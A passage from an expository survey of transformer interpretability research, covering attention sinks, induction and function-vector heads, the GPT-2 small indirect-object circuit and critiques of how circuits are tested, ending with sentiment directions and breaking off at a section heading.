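The most common attention pattern in BERT was a focus on the separator, a special token that marks the end of each passage. This pattern was unrelated to grammar. In layers 6 to 10, the separator received over half of all attention. It appears twice in a typical input of 128 tokens, so it would receive about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing. The head that links objects to verbs fits this, because at words other than nouns it mostly attends to the separator. Clark and colleagues also found that slightly changing the attention to the separator would have very little effect on BERT's predictions from layer 5 on, where this attention becomes heavy. Another possible explanation, that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read, fits less well.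 Heads at the separator should then attend broadly to the passage, but they gave over 90% of their attention to the separators themselves.

Softmax makes a head's attention weights always add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token matches. Researchers call the tokens that absorb it attention sinks. In models that read from left to right, the sink is usually the first token.

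Elhage and colleagues observed that the value vectors at these resting positions are small, so the head copies little even when it attends there strongly. They recommend multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector:

$$\text{weighted attention}_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert$$

Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 10% to "superb", whose value vector has length 5. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector gives 0.09 for the first token and 0.5 for "superb". A plot of the attention weights alone would make "superb" look unimportant, even though it supplies most of the head's output.

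### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before transformers became standard, many language systems were recurrent networks with one attention layer on top, and researchers often highlighted the words with the most attention as the reason for a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice, mostly on LSTMs that classify texts.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the prediction when the word is left out. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged only 0.37. They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the model had given the most attention to "waste". They found a different set of weights that put the attention on "was" and gave almost the same prediction. Shuffling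 the weights at random changed that prediction by a median of 0.006. They argued that a highlighted word can't be the explanation for a prediction if highlighting a different word would have led to the same result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights. The network had learned to compute attention jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had made up new weights for each review separately. Because a review averages 179 tokens and the output is a single number, many sets of weights should be expected to give the same answer. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

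Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. The simplest was to give every word equal attention. On two news datasets this hardly hurt the classifier, so those datasets couldn't be used to test whether attention explains its predictions. They also retrained the network with different random seeds to measure how much the attention weights vary by chance. On some of the medical data they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights were less surprising.

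Next, they trained a whole network to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. This worked, although its attention patterns differed less from the original's than the ones Jain and Wallace had constructed. Finally, they gave the attention weights to a simple model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) was 0.905 with the original network's attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative network's attention. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter.

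The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that their alternative networks are a problem for anyone who treats attention as the only true explanation of a prediction. The problem may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, a 2022 follow-up, tried to train such networks for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed to get different attention patterns.

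The output-value part helps explain why changing attention can have so little effect. If two positions have the same value vector $v$, then 0.9$v$ + 0.1$v$ and 0.1$v$ + 0.9$v$ both equal $v$, so it makes no difference which position gets the attention. This can easily happen in a recurrent network, because the state at "was" also reflects the words around it. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

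The same caution applies to transformers. A head that attends to the position of "was" reads the residual stream there, and heads in earlier layers may have copied information about "waste" into it.

### Induction heads

Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues discovered, are a clear example of heads that make sense only in combination with others.

Take the text "A B C A", which an induction head would continue with "B". A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, attends one token back from every position and writes what it finds there into the stream. Position 2 then holds the token B along with a mark that means "preceded by A". At the second A, the induction head's query encodes the current token, while its keys read the marks instead of the tokens themselves:

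| Position | Token | Mark left by the earlier head | Score from the second A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | 4 |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | 0 |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | 0 |

Softmax gives position 2 about 95% of the attention. The output-value part then copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of B. The match depends on the two heads' products together:

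$$\text{score}_{ij} \approx x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)_{\text{induction}}\,(W_O W_V)_{\text{previous}}\,x_{j-1}$$

The last term is $x_{j-1}$, the token before the one the head attends to. The formula also shows why a one-layer model can't form an ordinary induction head, because its keys can't depend on another head's output.

The mechanism doesn't depend on what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

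An attention plot would show only that the previous-token head attends one token back, not why, because the reason is in the weights of a later head. The two-head account is also incomplete. After correcting a software error, Elhage and colleagues found that two of their induction heads also read from a head that attends to several recent tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to show that the two-head account can miss much of what induction heads do.

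GPT-2 seems to have a second way of doing this. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position.

### A sudden change early in training

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. They measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and followed 34 models through training.

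In models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly. It rose from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as it does early on. The change happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and it was large enough to cause a visible bump in the training curve, where the loss suddenly fell faster. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

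The changes in individual predictions also fit. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at finishing "Dursley" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Olsson and colleagues went beyond this coincidence in timing with two experiments. First, they changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which meant a head could get the shifted information without an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. Second, they removed heads from small models. In those without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The evidence was only suggestive for models with MLP layers, since attention and MLP layers may produce the ability together.

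Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the large models and only about 15 snapshots of training, so their case there rests mainly on correlation, as they acknowledge. Alternatively, models may learn at this point in training to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one of several results. Olsson and colleagues did find heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also did more abstract things, such as attending to the matching word in a translation. This makes a wider role for induction heads plausible, but they chose the examples by hand.

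Later theory partly explains the sudden onset. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

In-context learning can also mean, more narrowly, picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as turning singular nouns into plurals. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose output encodes the task. Adding this output to the model's activations can make the model do the task without examples. These function-vector heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might, but some show no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

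*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The induction score measures how much a head, reading a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The function vector score comes from activation patching. Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced a head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

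In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But heads that ranked high on one tended to rank fairly high on the other, so removing the best induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters hurt accuracy on new tasks about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

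This contradicts Olsson and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two papers largely measured different abilities. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap shrank as models got larger. Because of the exclusion, Yin and Steinhardt's result also provides little evidence about heads that do both jobs.

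Induction heads can be essential for tasks that consist of spotting repeated structure. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced accuracy at predicting artificial token sequences to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and severely reduced it in a model with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

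Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads earlier in training, but they saw no heads change in the other direction. They speculate that learning induction helps models learn the more abstract mechanism that function-vector heads use.

### Explaining the attention scores

An attention pattern shows that a head attended to a word, and the output-value part shows what it copied. It is harder to say why the score was high. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, answered this for individual prompts. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features, many of which people can label. If feature $a$ has activation $\alpha_a$ and direction $f_a$ at the query position, and feature $b$ has activation $\beta_b$ and direction $f_b$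 at the key position, the score becomes

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a,b} \alpha_a\,\beta_b\; f_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K f_b \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each term belongs to one pair of features. If the two features have activations of 2 and 3, and the connection between their directions is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads' attention scores came from two kinds of match, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. An earlier attention step marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. In that step, a feature for first names matched one for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", so the head doesn't simply attend one token back every time. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature only in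 the keys at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

Kamath and colleagues also found heads that check whether two things match. When the model had to confirm that bananas are yellow, one group of heads responded to the match between "yellow" and "banana". With "red", another group responded to the mismatch. They found no clear sign that the model first computes the right color and then compares it with the stated one. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

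The method explains individual attention scores, but softmax makes the attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. If a pair of features adds 5 to the score of every position, it accounts for a large part of each score but has no effect on the weights, so researchers still have to compare positions by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead identifies small subspaces of the query-key space that correspond to interpretable properties, such as a word's category, and splits the scores among them in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

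In narrow domains, researchers can define in advance which patterns an attention head might attend to. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on Sudoku, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Each token places one digit in one cell. Many heads in the middle layers attended mainly to placements in particular rows, columns or boxes. Logit attribution showed that these heads lowered the scores of digits already present there and raised those of missing digits, consistent with the rule that each row, column and box contains every digit once.

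Kniazev and Fijalkow checked this by replacing the outputs of three heads with their averages. The logits of illegal placements rose in the region each head attends to and fell slightly in a comparable region elsewhere:

| Region the head attends to | Change in that region | Change in the comparison region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

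These heads are unusually easy to describe, and the ablation confirms that they do what their attention patterns suggest. But Kniazev and Fijalkow explain the output-value part much better than the query-key part, and they don't fully account for how the heads select the cells they attend to.

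## A complete circuit in GPT-2 small and how it was tested

The studies of attention heads described so far mostly explain one kind of head or one step of a computation. Wang and colleagues tried to explain a whole behavior, from the words of a sentence to the model's answer. They studied the name task (indirect object identification) by combining patching, attention analysis and the calculation behind logit attribution. Other researchers have since tested the resulting circuit more than any other in a language model, and their tests have supported some of its scores more than others.

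### The task and the comparison sentences

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested this by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, with either name first. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and it was higher 99.3% of the time. These figures compare only the two names. Many other words can follow "to", and the right name's average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task to study the model's mistakes, reports an accuracy of 79.7% on its own prompts.

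The researchers also filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and there was no right answer. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average over these sentences, calculated separately for each template and token position. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name is a likely next word.

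### Working backwards from the answer

Researchers number heads by layer and by position within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer. Wang and colleagues used path patching to corrupt each head's direct connection to the logits. The logit difference fell sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and rose sharply for 10.7 and 11.10.

The three helpful heads, which the researchers called name movers, attend mostly to the right name and copy it. Logit attribution supported this, because the more attention a head gave a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average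 head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

A name mover would copy "John" equally well if it attended to "John", so Wang and colleagues looked for what steers its attention. They used path patching again, this time on the connections into the name movers' queries, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend mainly from the last word to the second "John". When they corrupted these heads' connections to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They named the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

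These heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the position where "John" first appeared. To separate the two signals, the researchers took the four heads' outputs from altered sentences and patched them into the original ones. Swapping the first two names, for example, leaves the repeated name the same but changes its position. The resulting logit differences were:

| Name in the signal | Right position | Wrong position |
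|---|---|---|
| The repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the right position and −1 for the wrong one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The position seems to be relative, since adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference.

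The S-inhibition heads get the position from earlier heads that are active at the second "John". Some are duplicate-token heads, which attend directly to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which use previous-token heads to attend to the word after it. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

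In words, the circuit detects which name has already appeared, steers the copying heads away from it, and copies the name that is left. Its 26 heads fall into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Where they attend | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" to first "John" | Signal the repetition and its position |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after the first "John" to "John" | Mark that word for the induction heads |
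| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" to the word after the first | Signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last word to second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last word to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last word to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies | Mostly take over if the name movers fail |

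The backup heads are the least clearly defined class. Wang and colleagues found them when they knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, an example of self-repair. They chose the eight using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four behave much like name movers, and one writes mainly in favor of "John".

The explanation is also incomplete. The researchers didn't work out why induction heads, which normally help predict the next token, send a position signal here. They also left all the MLP layers running when they tested the circuit. Knocking out every MLP layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the heads can't do the task without those layers. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they again found a small number of heads with a large direct effect, but not all of these heads attended to the two names.

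### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit, with all other heads knocked out. A backslash means "without", so $M \setminus K$ is the model with the heads in $K$ knocked out.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to do about as well as the model:

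$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model uses. If either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, a circuit with only one would pass the faithfulness test. But if researchers knocked out that route in both the circuit and the model, only the model would still produce the answer.

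**Completeness** therefore requires the two to stay similar whatever part $K$ of the circuit is missing:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

The circuit did worst on this test. There are about 67 million ways to choose a subset of its 26 heads, so the researchers could try only some of them. The circuit and the model differed little when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. They then built subsets one head at a time, picking heads that increased the difference. This search found differences as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of the subsets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not explain what these mixed subsets had in common, so they don't know what the circuit is missing.

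**Minimality** requires every head to matter. For each head $v$, there must be some other set $K$ of heads such that removing $v$ after $K$ makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K$$

The set $K$ is needed because a backup head may have no effect until the main heads are removed. With the other two duplicate-token heads removed, removing head 0.1 lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. At the other extreme, with all the name movers and negative heads removed, removing backup head 9.0 lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41. Wang and colleagues counted any effect above 1% of the original logit difference as a pass, which is lenient because they could choose $K$ separately for each head.

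For comparison, the researchers built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the weaker ones. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it would rank higher on faithfulness alone. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete. But the step-by-step search found equally large differences for both circuits, so it gave no reason to prefer the full one.

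### What the 87% depends on

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit, changing one detail of the method at a time. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but measured its faithfulness by knocking out whole heads. Knocking out connections instead gave much higher scores. When the researchers also kept the connections only at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. This test is the closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, so a score that far from 100% counts against the claim.

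Scores were lower when the knocked-out parts received activations from a single three-name sentence instead of an average, and lower still when the researchers ignored token positions. Averaging activations over more sentences raised the score. So did calculating the ratio of the circuit's logit difference to the model's for each prompt and then averaging the ratios, instead of averaging the logit differences first. For example, suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.25, or 89%. The average of the two ratios, 75% and 200%, is 138%.

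Averages also hide large differences between prompts. On some prompts, the circuit's logit difference was tens of thousands of percent of the model's, which can happen when the model's difference is close to zero. Even the middle half of these scores could spread over 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

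They don't think there is one correct method, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit tested this way has to include the heads that compute it. Replacing activations with their average over other sentences with names keeps that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next.

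This explains why ACDC seemed to do badly on two small transformers with known circuits when it used activations from corrupted prompts. It was scored against the connections that matter when activations are set to zero, and some of those carry only the position of each token. Position is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching those connections changes nothing. When scored against the connections that matter under the method being used, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered both circuits perfectly.

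The name circuit has a further drawback as an answer key for AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent could appear to discover the circuit by remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's main head classes and refers to the published work on it. The answer is close enough to make this possible, though it contains errors. It credits the work to Anthropic, although most of the authors were at the research organization Redwood Research, and it says the S-inhibition heads lower a logit, when they actually redirect attention.

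### Comparing the circuit with random ones

Without something to compare it with, 87% is hard to interpret. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six published circuits, two of them built into small transformers by hand. They began with three strict tests:

- **Equivalence**: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts, with a tolerance of ten percentage points.
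- **Independence**: once the circuit is knocked out, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
- **Minimality**: removing any connection should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

The two hand-built circuits passed all three tests, and the name circuit failed all three. A circuit for induction in a small transformer passed the tests for independence and minimality.

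The equivalence test can be harsh because it counts how often the circuit does worse than the model but not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. The minimality failure is more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the name circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness.

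The name circuit did much better when compared with random circuits, which were built by adding paths from the input to the output until they reached a chosen size. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. So the heads that Wang and colleagues found account for most of the model's performance on this task, even though their list of connections includes some that are unnecessary and probably leaves out others that matter.

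Shi and colleagues also found a problem with judging a circuit by the damage its removal does. When they replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, knocking out the circuit did more harm than knocking out the entire model. This result disappeared when they set activations to zero instead, so the corrupted prompts caused it, not the circuit.

### Sentences in which both names are repeated

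If the model works by detecting the repeated name and avoiding it, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the model did slightly better than usual, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. This is good evidence for the general account, since the researchers used it to predict a new weakness. They acknowledge that someone could have found the same weakness without knowing the circuit.

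They tested only the full model, however. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on similar sentences and got a strange result:

| Times "Mary" appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
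| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit should have failed on the last two rows, because it has no way to choose between two repeated names. Instead, it did much better than the model because of how researchers test circuits. In the original sentences, only "John" appears twice, so the circuit includes connections into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John". The test replaces all other inputs to those heads with averages, including the one from the second "Mary". The heads therefore receive clear information about only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer, so the circuit can in effect rule it out.

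Nainani and colleagues then used path patching on the full model and found that it uses the same 26 heads for these sentences. Adding ten connections from the second "Mary" to the circuit's original 110 brought the ratio to just under 0.8, and another ten did the same for the sentences with three. They see this as a sign that the circuit generalizes well. That seems right for the list of heads, but the algorithm does not generalize as well. The rule "avoid the repeated name" gives no answer when both names are repeated, yet the model's logit difference of 2.12 still makes "Mary" about eight times as likely as "John".

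The order of the names is part of the explanation. When both names were repeated, the model's logit difference was about 2.8 if "Mary" came first and 1.2 if "John" did. Previous-token head 2.2 attends more to whichever name comes first, which may affect which one the later heads avoid. The original sentences would not have revealed this preference.

### Causal scrubbing

All these tests check whether the right heads are in the circuit, but they don't directly check the descriptions of what the heads do. For example, if Wang and colleagues had swapped the labels "name mover" and "S-inhibition", the circuit's faithfulness would still be 87%.

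Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test that includes the descriptions. The researcher writes the explanation as a small diagram of steps and states which part of the model carries out each step. The explanation then implies which activations are interchangeable. If part $n$ computes only the quantity $I_n$, its activation on an input $x$ can be replaced with its activation on any other input $x'$ for which that quantity is the same:

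$$a_n(x) \leftarrow a_n(x'), \qquad x' \text{ drawn at random with } I_n(x') = I_n(x)$$

For example, suppose that, according to an explanation, one part of a model checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. Its activation on the list (5, 6, 7) can then be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Parts that are irrelevant under the explanation can get their activations from any input. The procedure starts at the output, works back to the input, and makes as many of these replacements as possible at once. If the explanation is right, the model should do about as well as before.

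Wang and colleagues' results show how this could expose a mistake. Suppose someone claimed that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with those from any other sentence that has the repetition in the same place should then make no difference. But when Wang and colleagues kept the position and patched in an unrelated name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. The claim would fail because it leaves out the name signal.

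Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from other inputs, instead of zeros or averages, because later parts of the model may depend on a head's output staying in its usual range even when the head is irrelevant to the choice of name. An activation from another sentence stays in that range but has no connection to the right answer.

According to Redwood Research, the test can't rule out every wrong explanation, because it checks only whether a part distinguishes the inputs it should distinguish under the explanation. A vague explanation also passes easily because it permits few replacements. For example, the explanation that the whole model matters would pass perfectly. Miller and colleagues say the full procedure often takes too much computation because it treats every path through the model separately. Redwood Research demonstrated the test on a small transformer that checks whether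 parentheses are balanced and on induction heads in a two-layer language model.

### More than one explanation can fit

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and combining the results.

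The researchers found 85 different circuits in this network that gave the right answer every time. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started with two algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs. Both algorithms had perfect matches, in a total of 159 places in the network.

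XOR has only four possible inputs, so little evidence could rule out a wrong explanation. The circuits also only had to give the right output, so a completeness test might have rejected some of them. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, but larger networks had far more. The median number of circuit explanations was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

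Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks so should show why. In GPT-2 small, the 13-head and 26-head circuits are already two different accounts of which heads do the name task, and the smaller one is more faithful.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any explanation that works is good enough for predicting or changing the model's output. Asiaee looks for the components responsible for what a model gained from further training, defines them by the effect of patching, and accepts that more than one set may qualify. But finding out which algorithm the model uses requires evidence that rules out the alternatives. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle it, because several may be about equally simple.

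### Guarantees for circuits

The tests above all rely on a sample of prompts, and some work from 2026 tries to replace sampling with proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that proves properties of neural networks. Instead of trying many inputs, the software calculates bounds on what a network can output anywhere in a continuous range. To compare a circuit with the full model, they join the two into one network with a shared input and ask for proof that the outputs never differ by more than $\delta$:

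$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_M(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x$$

They can also prove that a circuit still matches the model when the activations outside it are replaced with any values they could take over a range of inputs. This addresses part of Miller and colleagues' criticism, because the result no longer depends on which sentences supply the replacement values.

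Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example is a network that combines the outputs of six parts with XOR ($\oplus$). For inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the parts output $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0. Equal terms cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | Parts 1 to 5 |
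| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | Part 1 |

Parts 1, 2 and 3 look minimal when parts are removed one at a time, but parts 2 and 3 cancel each other and can be removed together. A search that goes through the model once and removes whatever it can, as ACDC does, guarantees only the weakest grade of minimality. The example also shows that a minimal circuit isn't necessarily unique, since parts 3 and 5 work just as well as parts 2 and 4.

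On image models, the proven circuits stayed faithful across the whole range of inputs, whereas tiny changes made circuits found by sampling unfaithful. It is less clear what such a proof would mean for text, because changing a word's embedding slightly doesn't give another sentence the way changing a pixel slightly gives another valid image.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the dependence on the dataset by repeating the search on versions of the dataset with examples randomly deleted. It leaves components undecided when the evidence is unclear. The resulting circuit provably stays the same if up to a certain number of examples change. These circuits were also smaller than ordinary ones and worked better on unfamiliar data. The guarantee applies only to the original dataset, so a certified version of the name circuit could still misrepresent how the model handles sentences in which both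 names are repeated.

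## Circuits for sentiment in transformer language models

Judging sentiment requires a model to combine evidence from words in different parts of a text, whereas the name task only requires it to copy a word from the prompt. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 small and two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, judge sentiment. They first investigated how the models store sentiment, and then looked for the attention heads that use it.

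### Five methods and one direction

The researchers wrote short reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative. They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and looked for a sentiment direction in five ways:

- the difference between the average positive and the average negative vector
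- k-means, which sorts the vectors into two clusters without seeing labels, and then the difference between the cluster centers
- principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most
- the weights of a logistic regression probe
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradients to find the direction where patching changes the answer most.

They compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

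$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions found by any two methods had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction scored at most 0.02 with any of them. A similarity of 0.73 corresponds to an angle of about 43 degrees, so "nearly the same direction" is fair but inexact. The methods agree less in some other models. The published version of the study, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2024), reports similarities as low as 0.46 in Gemma-2B and 0.30 in StableLM-3B.

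The sentiment direction has sizeable entries in many dimensions of the residual stream, not just one, as one would expect when the axes are arbitrary.

To test whether the direction tracks sentiment in ordinary text, the researchers searched a large collection of web pages and took the 0.1% of tokens furthest along it at each end. GPT-4's sentiment labels agreed with the direction for 78% to 89% of these tokens, depending on the method. A token's position along the direction also depends on context. In "You never fail", the vector at "fail" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive side after a few layers. The vector changed sides between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of 27 such examples.

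### Patching and removing the direction

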